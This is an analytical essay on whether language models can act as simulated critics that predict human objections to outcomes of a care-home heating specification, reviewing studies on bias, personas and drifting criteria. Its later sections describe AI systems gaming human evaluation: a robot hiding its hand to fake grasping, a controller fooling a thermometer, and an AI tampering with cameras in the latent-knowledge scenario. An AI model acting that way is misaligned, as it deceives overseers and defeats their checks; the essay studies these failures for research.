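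Across 25 effects from eight studies, the general-purpose models missed the true effect size, d, by an average of 1.25 to 3.90. These errors are very large, since psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 a large effect. Chiron's average error was 0.22, and it predicted the right direction for 90.5 per cent of the effects for which the team tested direction.

Ye and colleagues blame inflated effect sizes on the lack of variety among simulated participants. Suppose real residents rate their comfort at 6 out of 10 on average when the lounge temperature is steady and 5 when it swings, with a standard deviation of 2. The effect size d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, is then 0.5. A model that matches both averages but simulates residents with a standard deviation of only 0.4 gives a d of 2.5.

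The same lack of variety also produces false positives. Suppose the average ratings of two groups of 100 residents differ by 0.3 by chance. If the standard deviation is 2, that difference is about one standard error, which is unremarkable. If the standard deviation is 0.4, it is more than five standard errors, and any statistical test will find it significant. Earlier studies cited by Ye and colleagues found such false positives when models simulated experiments in which people had shown no effect. A critic with this fault would report that residents prefer one harmless heating schedule to another when they have no preference.

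To correct this, Ye and colleagues trained Chiron to reproduce the variety in people's answers. Few researchers publish each participant's answers, so the team built artificial groups whose averages, standard deviations and effects matched the published figures for 63 experiments. The simulated participants in each group had the same prompt but different answers, and Chiron learned to produce the whole spread. In an earlier paper, *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million real responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's answers matched people's 36 per cent better in studies outside its training data.

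The general models' errors are so large that their simulated participants should not be used to judge how strong an objection is. This holds even though the comparison covers only eight studies, and scenarios from workplace psychology differ from those in a care home. Specially trained models still predict individuals' answers much less accurately than those of groups. Chiron correctly predicted a particular person's answer 50 per cent of the time, compared with 39 to 42 per cent for the general models. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, similarly reports that "digital twins", models that imitate one known individual, do not yet reproduce that person's views, so simulating a real resident cannot replace asking her.

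### Asking for a forecast instead of acting out the participants

Models exaggerate effects much less when researchers ask them to predict a study's result instead of having them play the participants. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked for the size of each effect and an uncertainty range. The models had no web access, and she tested each one only on papers whose results first appeared after its training cutoff. Her main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

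GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from the 21 most recent papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. On a comfort scale where residents' ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, that would be about a tenth of a point. Many effects in economics are small, so even a crude guess can have a low error, and Vivalt includes two simple rules for comparison. Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always guessing zero.

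She also fitted a line to predict results from forecasts. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts exaggerated the effects on average. The slopes were 0.86 for Opus 4.8 and Astra and 0.90 for Fable 5, so a forecast of 10 points corresponded to a real effect of about 9.

Better models and different subject matter must explain some of this improvement over GPT-4's doubled effects, but a third study suggests that the form of the question also contributes. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used models both to judge the direction of the effect in 30 classic human experiments and to play participants who act and respond to one another. On a net score for getting directions right, the best model reached 0.847 when judging and only 0.453 when simulating participants.

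Zheng and colleagues explain the gap with a hypothetical case in which people cooperate only when they expect to benefit, while a model always cooperates because its training made it agreeable. The model could predict people's beliefs exactly and still act differently from them. In a care home, twenty simulated residents might all politely put up with a cold lounge, even though the same model, if asked, would correctly predict that real residents would complain. Errors also build up when simulated people react to each other, and the models did worse on experiments with longer chains of cause and effect.

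This is a reason to ask a simulated critic "What share of residents would object, and why?" instead of running twenty separate role plays. Personas may still be useful for suggesting reasons, but the model's numbers are more likely to be right if it gives them as an outside forecaster.

In Vivalt's study, the models' stated ranges of uncertainty were also about as wide as they should have been, and the ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict. So reviewers could look first at outcomes where the critic's range includes both general indifference and widespread anger. Forecasts also tended to be more accurate when the study plans were longer, which is a reason to give the critic a full description of an outcome instead of a one-line summary. But the studies she used measured how interventions affected people, and few of those effects resemble a judgment that something is objectionable.

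Engineers should test a critic on the kind of prediction they will use it for. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small, now outdated models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) to simulate 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate messages in 62 countries. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as those of two standard statistical models, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large. Across countries, the realism of the answers and the accuracy of the estimated effects had a rank correlation of only 0.10. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

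The models also overestimated how well attitudes predict behaviour. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in one model's simulated answers. An accurate prediction that a resident would dislike the noise of a fan is therefore poor evidence that she would leave the room. Whether she would leave belongs in the world model, and engineers should learn it from observation.

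### Ranking outcomes and counting objectors

A critic can rank outcomes well and still count objectors badly. Imagine four outcomes in which every reading satisfies the heating rule.

| Outcome | Residents who object | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The lounge swings between 18 and 24 °C all afternoon | 80% | 98% |
| Bedroom fans run at full speed until eleven | 60% | 90% |
| The lounge stays at 18 °C all evening | 30% | 15% |
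| The dining room is at 19 °C for breakfast | 15% | 3% |

The critic gets the order exactly right, and its estimates have a correlation of 0.97 with the real figures. But the estimates are off by 19 points on average, in the direction we would expect from instruction tuning. The critic estimates that large majorities are nearly unanimous and that minorities are almost nonexistent.

The errors don't matter if reviewers only need to know where to start reading, because they will still see the swinging lounge first and the chilly breakfast last. The studies of moral scenarios and survey experiments suggest that even models from 2023 could rank familiar situations reasonably well, and ranking predicted objections requires little more.

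The errors do matter if the engineers set a threshold. Suppose they want to review every outcome to which at least a quarter of the residents would object. The cool lounge belongs on that list, but the critic's estimate of 15 per cent keeps it off. The engineers also need accurate percentages to decide whether a clause is worth the resources it uses. Keeping the lounge at 21 °C might use up the energy that would have heated a closed wing, and they can't weigh the cool lounge against the closed wing if they know only which annoys people more.

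Lowering the threshold from 25 to 10 per cent would put the cool lounge back on the list without adding the breakfast. A good ranking makes this simple repair possible, but the engineers can't tell from the critic's output that 10 is the right figure, so they have to ask some people.

### Correcting predictions with a small human sample

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two ways of dealing with inaccurate simulations. Researchers can improve the prompt or the training until simulated and real answers look interchangeable, which is often good enough for exploring ideas but carries no statistical guarantee. Or they can collect some human answers and use them to correct the predictions.

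Suppose a company runs many care homes with 2,000 residents in total, and wants to know what share would object to a lounge at 18 °C. The critic predicts yes or no for each of them from a short profile. The company then asks 100 residents, chosen at random, and calculates:

corrected share = (average prediction for all 2,000) + (average of real answer − prediction, for the 100)

Suppose the critic predicts that 70 per cent of all residents would object. Among the 100 residents whose answers are known, it predicts 68 objections, but only 52 people object. The critic overestimates by 16 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 54 per cent. This correction removes the critic's general bias because that bias affects its predictions for all residents and for the 100 in the same way.

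The company could also ignore the critic and report 52 per cent from the sample alone, with a standard error of about 5 points. The corrected estimate is more precise if the critic's errors vary less than the residents' answers. If the critic was wrong about 18 of the 100 people (it predicted 17 objections that they did not make and missed one), the standard error falls to about 4 points, as precise as a survey of roughly 160 people. If the critic was wrong about 40, the standard error rises to about 6 points, and the sample alone would be more precise.

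van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out this approach for randomised experiments. They show that the estimate stays unbiased however poor the predictions are, provided the design meets stated conditions, and they work out when the predictions make it more precise. Some versions of the method adjust how much weight the predictions receive, so that a weak model does less damage. Their software also helps researchers divide a budget between human answers and simulated ones.

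The method gives a better average for a group of people or outcomes, but it doesn't correct individual predictions. Asking 100 people about each of 10,000 candidate outcomes would make the critic pointless. Engineers could instead draw 200 outcomes at random, both flagged and unflagged by the critic, and have a panel judge them. Plotting the panel's answers against the critic's scores shows how the panel usually answers when the critic predicts 15 per cent, so engineers can set the threshold accordingly. Such a sample would reveal little about recall, because holes are so rare that it may contain only one or two.

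Using the plot for outcomes outside the sample also requires assuming that the critic keeps making the same kind of error. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* examines the equivalent problem for companies that test two versions of a product on their users. Correcting a model with past tests recovers the real effect only under two conditions, and the design of a test guarantees neither. If either fails, the estimate stays biased however many predictions the company generates. The simplest correction that Spotify's researchers tried, a straight line fitted to past results, failed their statistical check. For the care home, a correction that engineers have fitted to cool lounges and noisy fans may not hold for a complaint that nobody on the panel has had reason to make.

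## Do the predictions hold for unfamiliar outcomes and minority objections?

Most of the tests described so far used situations that people have often written about, and scored predictions of the average reaction. But the holes in a specification are often outcomes that nobody has described, or ones that hurt only a few people. A critic could correctly predict how nineteen of the care home's twenty residents would react to every outcome, and still miss every hole that harms only the twentieth.

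### One changed word

The moral scenarios on which Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 came from published papers, so GPT-3.5 may have learned from very similar text. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder and colleagues tested what happens when the wording stays familiar but the meaning changes. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 of the scenarios. For example, they replaced "shame" with "shave" in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him".

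They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded sentences, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The table gives the average ratings for five of the pairs.

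| Behaviour (original / reworded) | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Paid off debts before buying things for themselves / food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
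| Closed the lift door before an elderly neighbour / mosquito could get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

Across all 30 pairs, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points. The models' ratings moved by 0.42 (GPT-4o-mini), 0.75 (GPT-3.5), 1.18 (Llama) and 1.25 (CENTAUR). On the original sentences, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 (GPT-3.5) and 0.64 (Llama).

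The high correlations were fairly easy to achieve because people's ratings of the original sentences form two tight clusters, near +3 and −2.7. A rule that gave every good deed the same high score and every bad deed the same low score would correlate with those ratings at 0.99. The low correlations, on the reworded sentences, are worse than they look. People's ratings of the original and reworded sentences correlated at 0.54, so a model that matched people perfectly on the originals and kept the same ratings after the rewording would also have scored 0.54, slightly above GPT-4o-mini's 0.53.

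There are fair objections to the experiment. Some of the sentences are bizarre enough that a reader might take the mosquito for a typing error, although the instructions told both people and models that odd wording was not a mistake, and the sentences about the prisoners and the debts are not odd. People were also less sure about the reworded sentences. They disagreed more with one another, and on average they approved of helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection". Thirty sentences is also a small sample.

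The age of the models is a more serious problem. All four are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and there seems to be no published rerun on newer ones. Engineers can easily run their own, using pairs of sentences that differ by one word. For example, "The controller ran the bedroom fan after the resident left" describes routine ventilation, but changing "after" to "until" means the controller drove her out. A few dozen such pairs, with answers from a small panel, would show whether a particular model distinguishes the two meanings.

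### What newer models notice and what they leave out

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) offers indirect evidence that newer models are better at detecting small differences in wording. The study used groups of nearly identical claims, such as that a woman may expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner "because it's our anniversary" or "because I cheated on him". Saim and Jiang added an irrelevant emotion to each claim and counted how often the unreasonable claims in a group then received higher ratings than the reasonable ones. This happened in up to 20 per cent of groups with small models, but in only 3 to 4 per cent with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. A model that missed small edits would have trouble ranking such claims correctly. However, the claims come from a public benchmark released in 2020, which may have been in the models' training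 data.

A model can read a situation carefully and still explain it differently than people do. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment he never gave. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all judged a doctor who reported the fraud to be less self-interested, less intent on harming the colleague and more concerned for others than human respondents did.

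Wu and Shi also gave Gemma 4, a smaller open-weight model, a parallel story about an insurance employee and had it complete a sentence explaining his actions. People had mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of their answers, but Gemma did so in at most 1 per cent. Gemma's share rose to between 55 and 93 per cent when an extra sentence gave the employee a grudge.

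Both sides of the argument over simulated critics can use this result. Gemma applied a familiar reason to the story as soon as the text hinted at it, as supporters would expect, but it rarely supplied the reason without a hint. In the care home, the family of the woman who slept in the armchair may suspect that the managers froze her out to save money. If so, a simulated critic that assumes good motives will predict a milder complaint than theirs.

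An earlier paper, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), found that models broadly reproduced people's judgments of a whistleblower's character but described his motives differently. A simulated critic can therefore predict people's scores correctly but give reasons they would not. That is a problem when repairing a specification, because its authors use the critic's reasons to decide which clause to write.

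### Larger models further from the human average

Better models may not close the gap by themselves. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). He compared their ratings with a survey of Americans published in 2015. The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing roughly as people did, but most of them rated cruelty, unfairness and coercion as worse than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and indecency as less bad. They differed most from people on disloyalty, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's poor year. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

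This seems to contradict Ziems and colleagues, who found that prediction errors shrink as models grow. But they tested untuned models on predicting people's answers, whereas Kirgis asked commercial assistants how wrong something is. An assistant may rate disloyalty leniently and still predict correctly that most people would not. Schröder and colleagues likewise gave their models the same instructions as the human raters, along with some rated examples. Neither Kirgis nor Schröder and colleagues asked the models what people would say, which is the question a simulated critic should receive.

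Kirgis calls the results preliminary, and they rest on one human survey, but they fit a larger study reported in The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. In that study, training raw models to be assistants made them worse at imitating people, and the effect grew with each generation.

Engineers who ask a critic "Is this acceptable?" will get an answer based on the assistant's standards. Suppose a resident dies in the afternoon, her family goes downstairs to telephone relatives, and the controller registers the room as empty and turns off the heating. Although nobody is harmed or treated unfairly, the family may find it indecent to come back to a cold room. Kirgis's models underrated this type of objection.

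### Pressure and irrelevant detail

A critic's prediction should not change because the prompt mentions that an expert approves of the heating schedule. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving a reason. On factual questions, the models were more likely to correct a wrong answer under this pressure than to abandon a right one, with an average ratio of 1.58. On moral questions the ratio was 1.04, so pressure in either direction worked about equally well.

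That second figure may be weak evidence about moral judgment. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 per cent of the time on two-option questions, no better than chance. If their answers had no relation to the benchmark's, we would expect a ratio near 1. It is still worrying that strong pressure alone reversed more than a third of the moral answers on average, although GPT-4o changed only 13 to 15 per cent of its answers.

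Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues put short unrelated passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before a moral question. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant passages cut one small Llama model's probability of choosing the better action by more than 30 per cent on average. GPT-4.1's judgments of other people's conduct hardly changed, but its own choices in clear-cut cases got slightly worse. Some experiments have found that smells and noise sway people too, so a model unaffected by such details would not necessarily simulate human critics more accurately.

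Saim and Jiang found the same difference between small and large models. Adding an emotion moved the ratings of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by roughly a point on a seven-point scale, up for pleasant emotions and down for unpleasant ones. GPT-5.1's average rating moved by less than a third of a point. Their four human annotators showed no consistent pattern of this kind, but four people are too few to show how people generally respond.

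The instability therefore occurs mostly in weaker models, which engineers may be tempted to use to save money when they need 100,000 predictions. Engineers can leave phrases such as "the facilities manager has approved this schedule" out of the descriptions, then add them to a small sample to see whether the scores change.

### Residents who always act sensibly

Some outcomes are harmful only because somebody makes a mistake, and a critic that expects people to act sensibly will overlook them. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, in 9,831 problems that real people had already answered. In the simplest theory, a perfectly rational gambler picks the option with the higher expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

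When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule and 0.61 with the choices people really made. Those real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's real choices than its predictions about people had been.

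People make the same assumption when they interpret each other's behaviour, so a specification's authors may make it too. In a separate task, GPT-4o and human participants drew almost identical conclusions about what a person wanted from that person's choices.

These models date from 2024, and later findings are mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length are more rational than others and maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. But *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) found that models deciding how much stock to order repeated people's typical mistakes and could exaggerate them by up to 70 per cent. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) may reconcile these results. They found that more advanced models became more human-like in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

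If that division also holds for predictions, it is a problem for the care home, because residents' mistakes about heating are often false beliefs, such as that a radiator is on when it is off, or that it is still summer.

### Whose voice a persona has

Simulated critics have difficulty predicting minority objections even when everyone behaves sensibly. SimBench showed that tuned models overstate the majority's view, and Saim and Jiang cite work by Russo and colleagues in which models' agreement with people fell sharply as people disagreed more with each other. The obvious remedy is to ask the model to speak as a member of the minority.

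Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested this remedy with 3,200 participants and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. They collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders asked to imitate that group. They then checked whether four models' personas answered more like the members or the outsiders.

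The results varied by group and by question. The researchers asked four models, each playing a person with impaired vision, what life is like in American society, and compared the answers on six measures. In 18 of the 24 comparisons, the persona's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations. When asked about immigration, GPT-4 in this role said it could not fully see images of crowds at the border, as if blindness were the main influence on a blind person's politics. On narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, the personas did not show this distortion.

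Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training text. Writers seldom state their identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" may come from an outsider as easily as from a member of the group. They also found that the personas varied too little. When they sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. Training rewards the most likely continuation, which favours the most typical member of a group.

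Raising the setting that controls randomness did not fix this, because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. Other changes helped somewhat. For Black men and women, using typical names instead of demographic labels produced more faithful answers, with a few exceptions. When the aim was only to gather varied ideas, personas with random personal details usually did better than demographic ones. Engineers could therefore describe a resident who rises at five and has slept with the window open all her life, instead of "an 85-year-old woman".

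The four models date from 2023, and the oldest group in the study was aged 59 to 77. Newer models may do better, but the explanation applies especially to people with advanced dementia. They publish very little, so most of the text about them in a model's training data probably comes from relatives, nurses and doctors.

### Simulated patients

Several teams tried in 2026 to simulate vulnerable people more faithfully than a persona prompt can. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 516 published psychotherapy cases. One model turns a patient's profile into a network of triggers, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations, with arrows from causes to effects. A second model generates the patient's replies based on which parts of the network the conversation has activated.

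Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients from SimAI and three rival simulators for 15 minutes each. They rated SimAI the most authentic, with an average score of 4.60 out of 5, and one praised a severely depressed patient's exhausted replies, such as "Numb". SimAI scored lower than the best rival at staying in role, with 3.87 against 4.47. Li and colleagues caution that these ratings do not show that SimAI's simulated psychology matches what drives real patients.

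Two other simulators deal with dementia itself. *DemMA* (2026) imitates patients with different subtypes of the disease and reports that competing methods produce adequate language but do worse on clinical and behavioural realism. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) lets the user choose a stage of dementia and a task such as dressing, then generates speech and gestures. It warns that simulated behaviour may be stereotyped or clinically implausible without careful human checks, and that good performance in simulation may not carry over to real care.

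Experts judged the realism in all three projects. They can say whether a simulated patient resembles the patients they have met, but they are outsiders in Wang and colleagues' sense. A simulator could satisfy them all by reproducing the profession's view of dementia, including any gaps in it.

### A resident with dementia

Suppose the care home gives each resident a button to ask for more heat, and a new rule requires the room to warm by 2 °C within half an hour of each press, up to the limit of 24 °C. One resident has dementia and no longer knows what the button is for. She never presses it, so the controller satisfies the new rule in her room without doing anything. To stay under the energy cap, it holds rooms with no requests at 18 °C and uses the heat in rooms where residents ask for it. She sits still for most of the day and is cold all winter, even though every reading in her room is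 within the band.

The critic might be given the description "Bedroom 7 was at 18 °C all day, and its occupant made no requests for heat." A model that assumes people act sensibly will treat her silence as a sign that she was comfortable and give the outcome a low score. If the engineers add that she has dementia, the model has a reason to predict otherwise, much as Gemma did once the story included a grudge. But they will add this detail only if they already suspect that it matters.

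Asking the model to play the resident may not help either. The persona might press the button, or explain in fluent sentences that she feels confused, which a woman in her condition could not do. A plainer request would probably be more useful: "List the reasons why a resident might be cold and not press the button." Nurses and relatives have written a lot about this, so the model can draw on these outsiders' knowledge without presenting it as the resident's own words. The engineers can then check whether each reason applies to their residents.

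Asking real people to confirm predicted objections can also miss hers. Suppose one resident in twenty would be cold in this way, and the company asks ten residents, chosen at random from all its homes, whether they object to the button rule. There is a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten is affected. They would report that the button works well, and the engineers would record a correct prediction as a false alarm. A random panel would need 59 people for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected resident, and she might be unable to explain what was wrong. It would be quicker to ask the night staff which residents never use the button, then check whether those residents' hands are cold.

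## Would a perfect prediction of human reactions be enough?

Even a critic that made none of the errors described so far would miss some holes in a specification. It would state exactly how many residents, relatives and staff would object to any outcome it read about, how strongly and on what grounds. But intent means what people would accept or reject if they understood the outcome, and their reactions to a description can differ from that.

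### Harm that the description omits

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgments instead of a written goal. A person watched two clips of a robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to do whatever the network scored highly.

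OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the people who compared clips of the robot. A perfect model of those people would have predicted their approval, so better prediction could not have exposed the trick. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

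A heating controller could do something similar with a thermometer. Suppose T in the heating rule is the reading from a thermometer on the bedroom wall, right beside the warm-air outlet. Short bursts of warm air keep the reading at 20 °C while the bed, on the other side of the room, stays at 15 °C. If the description says only "Bedroom 4 was at 20 °C all night", no reader will object. Once the authors have fixed everything a perfect critic flags, any bad candidate outcomes that the specification still allows will have descriptions that look just as harmless.

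Adding detail to the descriptions would help, but maybe only up to a point. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose video people would like. Some of those plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. More cameras would make this harder, but a sufficiently capable system might fool them all. The AI must still represent the tampering somehow in order to predict the video, and the problem is how to get it to report that information.

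An obvious approach is to train the AI to answer questions about cases simple enough for people to check. Two kinds of system could do well in this training. A "direct translator" reports what the AI's own model of the situation implies. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers match whenever people are right, but if people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better. A perfect simulated critic is a human simulator by design. It predicts what people would conclude from the description, even if what the language model has learned about buildings suggests that the description is misleading.

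Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training on feedback about behaviour alone can't remove this ambiguity. Even if all the feedback is correct, such training isn't guaranteed to produce an honest system if the evaluators would make mistakes in some situation outside the training. The theorem doesn't show how likely this failure is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

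Engineers who audit a specification have an easier task than the diamond's owners. Their world model consists of equations they can read, so if it includes the air around the bed, they can print the temperature there. It is harder to know which of thousands of variables to print. As in obstacle analysis, the engineers could ask a language model for facts instead of reactions. For example, they could ask what a heating engineer would want to measure. A good answer would mention the position of the thermometer.

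*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an attempt to draw out this kind of knowledge through training. The model learns from oversight of varying quality, and users then ask it for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. If the training uses only feedback on the model's answers, Friedl and colleagues' theorem also applies, so the method might work but could not guarantee honesty.

### Imagined discomfort and real discomfort

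Residents who judge a description in October have to imagine how a cold lounge would feel in January. Psychologists have studied two ways this can go wrong. People may say they would do one thing in an imagined situation but do another when the consequences are real, which is called hypothetical bias. They may also mispredict their own feelings, which is called an affective forecasting error.

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 volunteers £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, a volunteer could spend up to £1 to weaken or cancel a painful electric shock to another person, whom they had met. The volunteers believed they were watching the shocks live, but the videos were recordings. On average they kept £12.52. Another 26 people, who only read about the task, said they would keep £1.53 on average. In a separate survey, 74 per cent of respondents expected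 people to be more protective of others when the shocks were real, the opposite of what happened. The groups were small and the researchers recruited them under different pretexts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

A critic that perfectly predicted answers to the written version would have output £1.53. The difference between what people say and what they do matters most for clauses that involve giving something up. Residents may readily agree on paper to an 18 °C lounge so that another wing can be warmer, then bring in electric heaters when winter comes.

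However, real behaviour is not necessarily a better guide to intent. The volunteers who kept their money showed that they were willing to profit from the shocks, but not that they found the shocks acceptable. A resident may get used to a cold bedroom and stop complaining while the cold continues to harm her health.

The setting of an imagined case can also affect how people judge it. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) studied trolley problems, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. People's judgments depend on the role of the person deciding, but this effect reversed when the researchers moved the dilemma to a more familiar context.

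Research on how well people predict their feelings is more reassuring. Early studies found that people overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them, which psychologists call the impact bias. In the experiments in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people overestimated both their pleasure at a good result and their displeasure at a bad one by about 0.5 to 0.7 points on a rating scale. But the size of the bias is disputed. According to *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Levine and colleagues attribute much of it to how researchers asked their questions. They argue that people accurately predict how they will feel about an event, but overestimate how much it will affect their feelings in general.

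*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that imagined reactions are useful. Every morning for two weeks, 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel. They overestimated their negative feelings by only 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and the events they expected to be worse than usual generally were.

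If residents can do the same, their forecasts are good enough to rank familiar outcomes, such as a noisy fan or a chilly breakfast. The forecasts may not be good enough for a lounge whose temperature swings between 18 and 24 °C every ten minutes, since few people have experienced that.

### Criteria that change as people read

A simulated critic can also only be perfect if the human reactions it predicts are stable. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine software practitioners tested EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Users choose criteria and grade some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen then selects the checks that best match those grades. The standard task was to judge how well a model had extracted names from 100 tweets.

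The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs but worked those criteria out while grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. One practitioner said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two began by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another gave bad grades to outputs they thought were fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

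The same could happen at the care home. A resident reads that her bedroom heating went down whenever she was at dinner, and she doesn't object. Ten outcomes later, she reads that the controller has learned when she gets up at night. She realises that she minds being tracked and wants to change her first answer. Even if a critic predicted both answers correctly, the engineers would still have to decide which to use.

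A study of nine people in sessions of about an hour cannot show whether their criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria do settle, because they depended on the outputs people saw. They compare the problem to the law, where new cases keep changing how judges apply a standard. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes but questions whether they are genuine drift or reactions to the examples shown. For a specification, genuine drift would be a reason to use the later answer, while reactions to the examples would be a reason to show people a wider range of outcomes before asking.

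People's ratings can also change when the example stays the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers' two ratings of the one idea that appeared both times agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The typical error in a single rating was about 1.6 points out of 10. If residents' objections were equally unstable, an outcome that someone would rate 6 on average would fall below the critic's threshold of 5 about a quarter of the time.

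The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance, so the study is better evidence that ratings are noisy than that standards move in a particular direction. Researchers were consistent in how much importance they gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility. This suggests that a resident's reasons ("I mind being tracked") may be a more reliable basis for a clause than her score.

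Supporters of simulated critics can reasonably answer that criteria drift is a reason to use them, because people discover what they care about by reading cases, and a critic selects cases worth reading. Eight of the nine practitioners were pleasantly surprised by how well EvalGen's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticizes tools that make users state all their criteria in advance, and argues that people also need to compare examples with different scores to see what separates them. The care home's engineers could show residents pairs of outcomes, let them revise earlier answers, and repeat a few outcomes to measure how consistent their answers are. The engineers will still have to finalize the specification at some point, and a new controller may later produce outcomes that would have changed people's minds.

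### Whose objection decides

Two people can write the same criterion and mean different things by it. All of EvalGen's users had a rule against hashtags in the extracted names. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out the name, and another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second user.

Disagreements about heating can be harder to resolve because people share rooms. Imagine that a perfect critic predicts these objections, from 0 to 10, to three evening temperatures in the lounge, all of which satisfy the heating rule:

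| Lounge temperature | 12 residents who feel the cold | 6 who prefer it cool | 2 whom heat makes ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 °C | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 °C | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 24 °C | 0 | 6 | 10 |

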